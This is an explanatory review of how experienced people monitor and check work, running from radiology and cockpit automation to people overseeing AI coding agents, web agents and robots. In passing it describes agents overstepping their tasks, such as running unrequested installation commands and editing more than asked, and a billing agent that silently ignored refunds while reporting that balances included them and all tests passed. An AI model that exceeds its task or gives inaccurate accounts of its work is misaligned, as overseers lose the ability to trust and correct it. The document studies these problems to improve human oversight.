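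If the effect is real, most experiments on radiologists overstate how well they perform in practice. Drew and colleagues put about ten nodules in each lung scan, and in a training experiment by Kok and colleagues, 20 of the 22 test images were abnormal. Abnormalities are far rarer in screening clinics.

After finding one abnormality, a radiologist is also less likely to report a second than if the second had been the only one in the image. This is traditionally called "satisfaction of search", from the theory that readers are satisfied with their first find and stop looking too early. Researchers have been moving to a name that does not assume this cause, as the title of Adamo, Gereke and colleagues' 2021 review indicates, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*.

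In a study of chest X-rays by Berbaum and colleagues, readers who missed a second abnormality had usually kept searching after the first and had looked at the one they missed. About 35% of these misses were recognition errors, 58% were decision errors, and very few were search errors. The pattern varies with the task, and Berbaum's group found mainly search errors in some kinds of abdominal examination. When Cain and colleagues asked non-experts to find faint letter Ts among Ls, search errors were the largest category but made up only 38% of the misses. Cain's group attributed another quarter of the misses to memory, because keeping the first target in mind left less capacity for finding the second. Telling people to keep looking after the first find would help with only some of these misses.

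### Does a fixed search order find more?

Many textbooks tell students to inspect a chest X-ray in a fixed order, for example starting with the windpipe and ending with the soft tissues and bones. The reasoning is that a fixed order makes people cover the whole image and therefore miss less.

Kok and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 75 second-year medical students to three kinds of training. One group learned to inspect images in a fixed order. Another learned to divide each image into nine parts and inspect them all, in any order. The third learned to look at whatever attracted their attention. Each student watched a video of about 30 minutes, practised on five images and then searched 22 new ones containing 54 abnormalities.

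| Training | Image covered | Time to first fixation on an abnormality | Abnormalities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 64.6% | 12.0 seconds | 45% |
| Full coverage | 66.7% | 10.6 seconds | 39% |
| Whatever attracts attention | 59.7% | 6.7 seconds | 47% |

Students who learned a fixed order found no more abnormalities than those who followed their attention, and took longer to reach each one. The full-coverage group found the fewest. Across all the students, the correlation between coverage and abnormalities found was 0.13, although with this many people the true value could be from about −0.1 to 0.4.

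The experiment is a weak test of what a well-practised routine can do. The training was short, it changed coverage by only a few percentage points, and students did not always follow it. Dividing the image into nine parts also cuts across the anatomy, which may have distracted the full-coverage group. But other studies found similar results. In another randomised trial, by Van Geel and colleagues, training made medical students more systematic but improved neither their coverage nor their detection of abnormalities. Carmody and colleagues found that radiologists were less accurate when they saw a chest film in six sections, one at a time, than when they could see the whole film. Berbaum and colleagues found that making radiologists use a checklist worsened their performance, perhaps because it interrupted habits that already worked.

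Waite and colleagues, however, describe one study in which physician assistants learned specific eye movements for reading chest X-rays and became better at finding nodules. The physician assistants were looking only for nodules, while Kok's students had eight diseases to consider, so a routine may help more when people know exactly what they are looking for.

In Kok and colleagues' comparison of students and radiologists, the radiologists moved through different images in a more similar sequence than the students did, even though they covered less of each image. This consistency may come from knowing where to look, in which case copying the sequence would not give a student that knowledge. The comparison used only normal images, so it cannot show whether the more consistent readers would have missed fewer abnormalities.

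Radiologists are still advised to search in a fixed order. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) recommends a consistent search strategy and checklists for reading mammograms. Kok and colleagues propose that readers search freely, form an opinion, and only then use the list to check it. In studies of heart tracings, people performed better when they re-examined the tracing after making a first diagnosis. Kok and colleagues did not test their proposal on X-rays.

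## Piloting: watching a machine that usually works

An aircraft keeps moving while its pilots look elsewhere, so they can't return to the same view as a radiologist can with an X-ray. Airline pilots now spend more time monitoring instruments than flying by hand, and the automation they monitor seldom fails. Of the three older fields, piloting is the closest to supervising AI agents. Like the overseer of the billing agent, a pilot watches a machine take a series of actions, nearly all correct, and has to step in before a wrong one does harm.

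Airlines divide this job between two pilots. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks the flight path and the other pilot's actions, and usually works the radio. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that poor monitoring contributed to 84% of the major accidents it reviewed, according to *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots’ expertise* (Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse, 2021). The Board reviewed only accidents that involved the crew, so the share among all accidents is probably lower. The figure also doesn't show how often crews monitor just as poorly and land safely.

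### The instrument scan

Pilots look from one instrument to another in a repeating pattern called a scan. The scan usually centres on the attitude indicator, an artificial horizon that shows whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level. The instruments around it show airspeed, altitude, heading and vertical speed (how fast the aircraft is climbing or descending).

*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) collects the official advice on scanning. In a radial scan, the pilot looks at the attitude indicator 80 to 90% of the time, glances at one other instrument, and returns to the attitude indicator before glancing at the next. In a rectangular scan, the pilot checks all the instruments in turn. This is exhaustive, but the pilot takes longer to get back to whichever instrument matters most at that moment.

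Pilots' real scans vary a lot. Haslbeck and Zhang recorded 51 Airbus pilots flying an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots spent only 32% of their looking time on the attitude indicator, and short-haul pilots spent 26%. Among the short-haul pilots, those who used a radial scan strayed further sideways from the approach path than those whose eyes moved in triangles. The textbook pattern is therefore a poor test of a pilot's skill.

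According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) handbook, beginners may scan quickly without knowing what they are looking for. They also tend to stare at one instrument, leave one out, or rely too much on the one that is easiest to read. For example, a beginner making a 90-degree turn may watch the heading throughout, although they don't need to check it again for about 25 seconds. Experienced pilots adjust the speed and order of their scan to what the aircraft is doing.

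This adjustment depends on prediction. A pilot who knows the aircraft should level off at 10,000 feet looks at the altimeter just before the aircraft gets there. Airlines call this predictive monitoring, as opposed to reactive monitoring, in which something on the display attracts the pilot's attention.

### More looks, and shorter ones

Lounis and colleagues compared 16 airline pilots, who averaged 4,322 flight hours, with 16 people from an aerospace engineering school who knew what the instruments meant but had never flown. Each person made three landings in a simulator modelled on the Airbus A320, with the autopilot off. They had to hold a set speed and heading and keep the vertical speed within limits. In two of the landings they also had to call out the distance to the runway, every half nautical mile in the easier version and every fifth of a mile in the harder one.

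The researchers divided the cockpit into ten areas, including the view out of the window. In the table below, a look lasts from when the eyes enter an area until they leave it.

| Average per landing | Pilots | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of looks | 188 | 137.5 |
| Length of a look | 1.10 seconds | 1.51 seconds |
| Deviation from the set speed | 2.7 knots | 5.5 knots |
| Deviation from the vertical speed limits | 258 feet a minute | 565 feet a minute |
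| Missed distance calls | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Multiplying the number of looks by their length gives about 207 seconds for the pilots and 208 for the novices, out of 233 seconds recorded. The pilots spent about the same time looking as the novices but divided it into more, shorter looks, so their knowledge of each instrument was more up to date.

The pilots also looked at more of the cockpit than the novices, who kept mostly to the main flight display. In the landing without distance calls, the pilots' most common sequence of three looks was from the window to the engine and systems display and back. They made this sequence about 17 times. Nobody had asked them to watch that display, but it may have helped them judge engine power.

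The pilots looked around in a less predictable order than the novices did, but they shared more sequences with one another. These habits weakened under pressure. Of four common sequences in which pilots looked at three different places, two remained during the easier calling task and at most one during the harder one. The pilots still kept closer to the set speed than the novices in the hardest landing, deviating by 2.9 knots on average, compared with 8.1.

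Lounis and colleagues think the professionals flew better partly because they scanned better, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of scanning from that of skill at the controls, which the novices had practised for only two landings. Comparing professionals with people who have never flown also exaggerates the effect of experience. The difference in where and how long pilots look is better supported, because Kasarskis and colleagues also found more fixations and shorter looks among pilots with 1,500 to 2,150 flying hours than among pilots with 40 to 70.

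### Finding a frozen instrument

Landing by hand tests flying more than supervision. In *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance?*, Brams, Hooge and colleagues (2018) tested monitoring alone. They analysed data from 24 airline pilots and 26 people who had never flown, each of whom watched 16 half-minute videos of a cockpit in flight. In 12 of the videos, one of six instruments froze at an unpredictable moment, and viewers had to click on it as soon as they noticed.

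Pilots scored 64.3% and non-pilots 48.2%. Someone who reported no fault every time would have scored 25%, because four videos had none. Pilots also clicked sooner, after 9.4 seconds compared with 10.7 for non-pilots, but this difference could be due to chance.

A frozen instrument looks exactly like one that is holding steady, so a viewer has to know that the reading should be changing to recognise the fault. Pilots first looked at the frozen instrument 2.7 seconds after it failed, long before the average click, so the first look was often not enough. Even pilots got about a third of the videos wrong, although they had been told what kind of fault to look for and three quarters of the videos contained one. Real instruments fail far less often, so if the prevalence effect from radiology applies, pilots would miss a larger share of real failures.

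The pilots' gaze differed from the non-pilots' in much the same way as in the landing experiment. Their looks were shorter, averaging 0.51 seconds compared with 0.68 for the non-pilots, and they switched between areas more often. They looked out of the window about a quarter as often, which made sense because all the faults were on the instrument panel.

But these habits do not explain who found the most faults. The eight best pilots made fewer looks per area than the eight worst (68 against 85) and jumped less often between opposite sides of the panel, though their looks lasted about as long. Brams and colleagues suggest that the worst pilots searched more exhaustively and moved their eyes too fast to take in what they saw.

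The groups had only eight people each, and the researchers made many comparisons, so this result needs replication. Recordings also stopped when a viewer clicked, so quick viewers had less time to accumulate looks, though the researchers report similar recording lengths in all groups.

A study by Harris and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among 18 airline pilots in a virtual-reality simulator, those with more experience made fewer fixations and searched in a more predictable order. Pilots seem to look more often and more briefly than novices, but among qualified pilots, the better or more experienced ones seem to look less often. Pilots may first learn to read instruments quickly and later learn which looks they can skip, but this is a guess, because none of these studies followed the same pilots over the years.

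### Labels that pilots skip, and labels they accept

An autopilot has different modes, such as climbing at a set speed or holding an altitude. Small labels at the top of the main flight display show which modes are in use. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to a Boeing report quoted in AeroSafety World (2008).

A wrong mode can go unnoticed. On the Boeing 747-400, for example, changing the cruising altitude in a certain way puts the automation into a mode where the aircraft will not begin its descent unless the pilot takes an extra step. The altitude and speed look normal until the descent is due.

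Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens included this trap in an experiment on how experienced pilots monitor automation. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers, all of whom flew only the 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter acting as the second pilot. Three times during the flight, the researchers seeded a fault by changing a label to a mode that made no sense at that moment, without changing what the aircraft did.

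Pilots spent 2.5% of their looking time on the mode labels, compared with 31% on the main flight display as a whole and 25% on the map. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was in use, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself.

Each time a false label appeared, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it. Only one pilot noticed that a label was wrong, and only once. In the terms used for radiologists' errors, the 8 to 10 who didn't look made search errors, and nearly all the others made recognition or decision errors. Getting every pilot to look at the label would have prevented few of these misses.

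The pilots' habit of watching speed and altitude would fail them in the descent trap, where neither gives any warning until it is too late. The habit was arguably reasonable in this case, because the aircraft was flying correctly and both readings were accurate.

Other experiments confirm that pilots skip the labels, though how often varies. In a study by Björklund and colleagues, pilots never looked at about 40% of 418 mode changes. Dill and Young found more attention to the labels, with at least one of the two pilots looking at them for about 12% of the flight. A pilot who doesn't look may still know the mode because they just selected it or heard a colleague call it out.

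A second pilot helps less than one might hope, because both pilots tend to look in the same places and so are likely to miss the same things. In Björklund's study, the pilot flying checked 56% of mode changes and the pilot monitoring 65%. If their lapses were independent, both would miss only about 15% of changes. But Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, recorded 17 Boeing 737 crews and found that both pilots distributed their attention in much the same way during approaches.

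Pilots can fly for years without discovering that they misunderstand one of the automation's modes. Mumaw explains that airlines taught new pilots only the basics of the automation and expected them to learn the rest on the job. But the automation gives them little feedback about its internal state, and they usually have no teacher with them.

### The SEEV model

Wickens and colleagues developed a model of where people look when they monitor a complex workplace such as a cockpit. It is called SEEV, after its four components:

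- **Salience** is how strongly a display attracts the eye, for example by flashing.
- **Effort** is the work of looking there, such as turning the head.
- **Expectancy** is how often the person expects to find something new there.
- **Value** is how much the information matters to the task.

Effort discourages looking and the other three encourage it. In its simplest form, with equal weights, the model is a sum:

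attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Suppose we score each component from 0 to 3 for the mode labels. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works.

| Situation | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed for an hour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The pilot has just selected a new mode | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| The automation has just changed mode by itself | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
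| The same change, a little later | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

After a mode change, the display draws a green box around the new label, which raises its salience until the box disappears. If the aircraft is climbing, the altimeter might score 1 − 1 + 3 + 3 = 6, compared with 5 for a mode change the pilot did not expect. The pilot is therefore more likely to look at the altimeter, and the box soon disappears. AeroSafety World reports that, in Boeing's research, pilots missed 30 to 40% of mode changes despite the box.

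Experience mainly changes expectancy and value. A pilot who knows that the automation tends to change mode at the start of a descent might raise the label's expectancy from 0 to 2 at that point, and the label would then score higher than the altimeter. But experience can also lower the label's score. Someone who has seen thousands of correct labels will expect nothing new from the next one, although how often they should check a reliable display depends on more than that expectation.

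If these numbers were right, pilots would check the label much more often after selecting a mode themselves than after an automatic change, but Björklund and colleagues found no significant difference. Pilots may feel that they already know what they selected, which would lower the value of looking. The model also predicts only where people look, so it cannot explain why most of the pilots who looked at a false label accepted it.

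### The regular sweep

Experienced radiologists and experienced pilots both look selectively. An X-ray doesn't change while a radiologist studies it, but an airspeed that was right a minute ago may now be dangerously low, so pilots regularly recheck instruments that showed nothing wrong last time. The FAA advises pilots to check the mode labels after every change they select and after every distraction, and to monitor the instruments under autopilot just as they would when flying by hand, whether or not anything looks wrong.

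With some faults, nothing looks wrong on the display a pilot is watching. Van Dijk and colleagues made the airspeed on the captain's display drift slowly away from the airspeed on the first officer's. Pilots could see the difference directly only by comparing the two. The more time they spent checking each other's displays, the sooner they discovered the fault. The evidence is limited because the study had only six crews, but it supports a habit of cross-checking before anything seems wrong.

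Pilots can stop scanning their instruments when one task absorbs them. In a simulator study by the French accident investigation agency, one pilot who had broken off a landing concentrated for 22 seconds on reaching the right altitude, and the aircraft strayed sideways off its path. The pilot monitoring was busy with the flaps and did not notice the deviation either.

Crews scan their displays differently once they know that something is wrong. Van de Merwe and colleagues told pilots to expect a malfunction without saying what it would be, then simulated a fuel leak. The pilots shifted their attention from the flight and map displays to the engine and systems display. Crews who kept their scan structured and widely spread diagnosed the leak faster and more accurately, so some broad scanning seems to help even when crews already know there is a problem.

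*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) describes monitoring as "sense-making, not scanning". The pilot has to know what each reading should be and compare it with what the instrument shows. That knowledge also affects where the pilot looks next. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues), 19 first officers faced several monitoring problems, such as extending the flaps at the right moment. Those who succeeded shifted their attention to the display that mattered most for each problem, while those who failed showed no clear shift from one problem to the next.

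## When experienced people interrupt a running agent

Most of the evidence about people supervising running AI agents comes from software logs of what they click and type, and from what they tell researchers. This evidence shows when people step in, but seldom what they were looking at beforehand. In aviation, by contrast, eye trackers show what pilots look at while an autopilot flies.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

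The largest study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), analysed how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before every action by default, but users could switch on full auto-approval to let it act without asking. They could also interrupt it during a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

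| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which newcomers check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

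Some interruptions fit this description well. In one session from *SWE-chat*, a user asked the agent to change a README file, which describes a project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

But people also interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, the user had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements, which can all happen when nothing has gone wrong.

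### Other explanations for the same figures

Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they have little need to interrupt. After they switch to auto-approval, they can stop a bad action only by interrupting, so they would interrupt more often even if they were no more watchful than before.

Something besides greater use of auto-approval probably contributed to the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. For the increase in auto-approval from 20% to 40% to account for the whole rise, people at every level of experience would have to interrupt about 21% of turns under auto-approval and 1% under manual approval. Anthropic did not publish the two rates separately, but such a wide gap seems unlikely.

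Experienced users may object less often overall. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that rate, if refusals were independent, someone who saw five prompts per turn would refuse at least one in 14% of turns, whereas experienced users interrupt 9% of turns. This comparison is only an illustration, because the 3% covers all users at a later date, but it shows why researchers should count refusals and interruptions together.

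Longer turns could also lead to more interruptions because they leave more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption each minute stayed the same, turns would need to be about 1.8 times as long to raise the interruption rate from 5% to 9% of turns. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users' turns may have grown longer without raising the median, because newcomers with short turns were joining quickly. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic also found that the agent did more work per prompt for experts.

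The experienced users may also have differed from other newcomers from the start. For example, 20 of 100 newcomers might use auto-approval while 80 approve by hand. If 50 of those 80 quit the product and everyone else stays, the share using auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. This is a serious possibility because the sample included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

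Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder work, and people interrupt more on complex tasks. Supervision can become more reactive within a single session, without months of practice. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions in code editors, found that developers began by setting out the task and its limits, then increasingly responded to the agent's output and to failures.

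Finally, some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people discovering the setting. In August 2026, after the study, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, so an automated check reviews actions in place of the user. Many newcomers now never go through a period of approving every action, so a repeat of the study would probably find a different pattern.

A change of strategy is still a plausible part of the explanation, but establishing it would require following the same people on comparable tasks. The study also didn't record where users looked or how many faults they caught, so it shows what experienced users prefer but not whether that is safer. This matters because Anthropic uses the findings to argue against rules that make people approve every action, saying these would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

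Even a clear trend in how often people interrupt an agent would be weak evidence of how well they supervise it. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so these users may have supervised just as well while intervening less.

### Waiting longer before helping a robot

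A simulator can give everyone the same task, which removes several of these difficulties. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. The researchers classed 11 people as novices, 11 as intermediates and 5 as experienced, based on their self-reported backgrounds.

Everyone watched the same four recordings, in which the robot eventually got stuck or took a poor route. They could step in once per recording by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

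Novices stepped in earliest, usually in response to an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. The other two groups gave the robot more time to free itself, waiting until closer to the failure point, which in most recordings was when it had been stuck for ten seconds. One intermediate operator waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot "sometimes figures out an issue" in that time. The intermediates had never used this simulator, so their patience probably came from general knowledge of robots or AI.

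The robot explored more after help from intermediate or experienced operators than after help from novices. Novices' help made no clear difference compared with leaving the robot alone.

The robot explored better when operators intervened later, but the delay may not have been the cause. Experienced operators also gave better directions, pointing the robot away from trouble, while novices and intermediates sometimes sent it into a narrow tunnel where it would struggle. Timing may still matter by itself. Intermediates gave directions more like the novices' but waited almost as long as the experienced operators, and the robot explored more after their help than after the novices'. To test this directly, researchers could ask novices to choose a destination at the moment an experienced operator would have intervened.

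All these results are less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the analysis treats 108 runs from 27 people as independent. Even with that assumption, the overall difference in area explored was only modestly significant (p = 0.036).

In one recording, the robot did better alone than with human help. It drove without serious trouble until late in the mission, then turned into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people corrected this. Anyone who had stepped in earlier never saw the mistake, because their recording had stopped. It was also harder to notice than a stuck robot, because the robot kept moving.

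Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2.

Experienced people interrupt Claude Code more often but wait longer before helping a robot. These findings are compatible because the first is about how often people step in and the second is about when they do. Anthropic did not report whether its experienced users interrupted early or late in a turn, and the robot study allowed only one intervention.

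### Developers who seldom watch

A stuck robot may need help immediately, but a developer can often let a coding agent finish and then inspect the result. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed usually worked this way. Twelve of them used agents daily, but most never chose to read the agent's stated reasoning during a run, and the few who looked at it only skimmed it.

One developer treated long runs as a warning sign because they had learned that after half an hour to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Using this kind of agent familiarity requires no understanding of the code, but it would not help someone notice that the agent had dropped the refunds in the billing job during a run of normal length.

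The developers used four shortcuts to make reviewing the finished work manageable.

| Shortcut | How it could fail in the billing job |
|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The plan includes refunds, but the code ignores them |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | No test includes a refund |
| Skim the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd | The faulty line looks like the lines around it |
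| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The overseer does not know that a refund should lower the balance |

Relying on the plan is particularly risky, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps. Overseers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects check least where they are least able to notice a fault by chance. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing agents catches some mistakes, but both can misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, just as two pilots can neglect the same display.

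Relying on tests can also be a sensible way to look selectively. One developer argued that people could stop reading the agent's code if they took full responsibility for the tests. In the billing job, this developer would look for a test that includes a refund and find none. An overseer who relies on tests can therefore catch the fault by examining the tests themselves, but would miss it by checking only their results.

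The researchers did not measure how many faults people caught, so the interviews cannot show how well the shortcuts work. They also interviewed no beginners, so they cannot say whether these habits come with experience or nearly everyone adopts them.

### Developers who keep close control

Another study from the same period seems to contradict the interviews. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience and surveyed 99 more. The title refers to "vibe coding", or trusting an agent's code instead of reviewing it carefully.

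Nine of the 13 developers worked on tasks within their own field, and all nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others worked on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead. They did not always read its code, but they closely watched its decisions and what the program did. Two of them, for example, refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.

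Differences in job size explain much of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues' participants typically gave the agent about two steps per prompt. Two participants had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. A developer who reviews the work after every two steps keeps close control without watching it live. Dhanorkar and colleagues' developers also split their work into small pieces.

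The studies differ on how thoroughly people reviewed the results. Huang and colleagues watched participants over a video call as the participants worked and explained their thinking aloud, which may have made them more careful than usual. Interviewees, by contrast, describe their habits over many weeks, including days when they were in a hurry. The tasks may also have differed. Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study reviewed prototypes much less strictly than code that had to fit into a larger system.

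In Huang and colleagues' study, people who knew the subject read every change, while those who knew it less well relied more on how the program behaved. This does not fit a simple shift from checking everything to looking selectively as expertise grows. One possibility is that experienced developers keep each piece of work small enough to check in full. But only three people let the agent lead on unfamiliar work, and everyone in the study was an experienced developer, so the results are a weak basis for a general rule.

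A year later, experienced developers were still dividing their attention. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 of them work and asked them to diagram how they supervised agents. The developers distinguished monitoring, when they followed what the agent was doing, from waiting, when they did other work or watched YouTube. Some alternated between the two, including one who would read for a while, leave, then come back and stop the agent if "something seems really off".

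Developers who work this way intervene when they notice something wrong, but they go long stretches without watching. A developer who returns after twenty minutes can still find a fault, but by then the agent may have built a lot of work on top of it. In Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues also analysed, developers said that making detailed plans before a run let them leave agents alone for longer.

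### Four patterns among users of web agents

People step in differently even when they do the same tasks. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operates websites. Ten tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6.

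For each person, the researchers measured how often they stepped in, how many steps they took themselves, how late in the task they acted and whether they handed control back. An algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups.

| Group | How often they stepped in | When | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually kept control and finished the task |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Took turns with the agent |
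| Hands-off | Hardly ever | Not applicable | Let the agent finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Made a short correction and handed control back |

The researchers set the algorithm to find four groups, so each group has five people on average. A larger study might well divide people differently.

Guo and colleagues did not connect the groups with expertise, and a user's actions alone don't show how experienced they are. A hands-off user might know from long experience that the agent handles such tasks well, or might not be paying attention. A takeover user might be an expert who finishes the job faster alone, or a beginner who doesn't know how to correct the agent.

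Participants said they stepped in when the agent clicked on the wrong thing or kept repeating an action that did not work. They also stepped in when they discovered what they wanted only by watching. For example, they might ask for toothpaste, see the agent's choice and realise that they cared about the brand. Other times they helped with things the agent could not do, such as solving the puzzles that websites use to block bots.

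Some people stopped the agent before anything went wrong, especially on tasks they were repeating because of an earlier error. In these cases experience did change when people intervened, but it did so through memory of a particular failure, and years of practice may have little to do with it.

The researchers also trained language models to predict when a person would step in, based on the screen and the steps so far. The best model scored 0.30 on a scale where 1 means finding every intervention with no false alarms. The models may have had too little training data. But an anomaly is a departure from what someone expects, and the screen doesn't show, for example, that a user dislikes a particular toothpaste.

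### When developers want an agent to ask

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They had used agents for a median of one year, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. This suggests much more live supervision than the 2025 interviews did, though some respondents may have counted an occasional glance as watching.

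Developers also rated how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The task may still matter, because the unexplained 70.3% may include differences within an activity, such as between writing code for a throwaway demo and for a banking system.

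The most common reasons for stepping in were departures from what the developer wanted. The agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Recognizing that an approach is too complicated often takes subject expertise, but anyone who reads a list of changed files may notice that the agent has edited too many.

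Developers tended to want an agent to consult them at points where they had seen agents fail. Among those who had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to ask when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who had stepped in because a job used too much time or money, 63% wanted a warning when a job used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. People seem to learn from particular failures, which may leave them unprepared for other kinds.

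Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Few experienced users want an agent to consult them only when something looks wrong. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, which makes people look even when nothing seems wrong. Only two preferred it to check in just when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites an experiment with 48 people, in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to confirming everything at the end.

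A plan may be a particularly useful checkpoint. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Some may just want to refine a reasonable plan, but the difference suggests that users consider plans more carefully than permission prompts.

An agent can also decide when to ask for help. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study preferred the robot to ask for help. But this works only when the agent detects that it is uncertain. The billing agent reported that balances included refunds and that all tests passed, so it had no question for the overseer.

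## Which faults experienced people find in an agent's finished work

An agent can't ask for help with a mistake it hasn't detected, so someone has to find the mistake in the finished work. Dissanayake and colleagues could measure how well people do this because they had planted the faults themselves.

### Who fixed the silent defects

Thirty-six people each completed six short Python programming tasks with the help of a coding agent. Before handing over each task, they had to run a set of automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect but passed the checks. In the remaining two, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

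People readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%) at tasks that had one. Those who rated their Python skill higher did better. The 6 beginners fixed 16.7% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the 7 advanced programmers 57.1%.

This trend is modest. Skill ratings account for about 12% of the variation between people, and if skill made no difference, a trend at least this strong would appear about 4% of the time. The six beginners together fixed two defects, so one more fix would have raised their rate to 25%. Even the advanced programmers left more than 40% of the defects unfixed.

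The result also covers only programming ability, which is one part of subject expertise. Participants had a written brief describing what each program should do, so they didn't need to know how billing works. Someone overseeing an agent on a real billing job may need that knowledge too.

Often delegating long tasks to AI made no detectable difference to how thorough people were or how many defects they fixed. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a weak or even moderate effect. The tasks also gave experience with agents little chance to help, because knowing that an agent drifts in long sessions is useless when it writes a single short function.

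Success depended heavily on the particular fault.

| What the program should do | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left out people who had already attended another class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed, even if a later one existed | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
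| Order a waiting list | Used a member's first listed request, even if another was earlier | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges and refunds | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

People found the easiest fault in 75% of attempts and the hardest in 8%, a wider gap than the one between beginners and advanced programmers. With about 12 attempts per task, the exact rates are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The billing brief mentions refunds, which gives people a reason to test one. To find the timetable fault, a person has to think of a class that starts exactly when another ends, and realise that the two do not overlap.

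### Why most checks missed the fault

Billing was the easiest task, yet many reasonable tests would not have exposed its fault. The amounts below are invented.

| Test | Correct total | Faulty program's total |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $20 refund | $30 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

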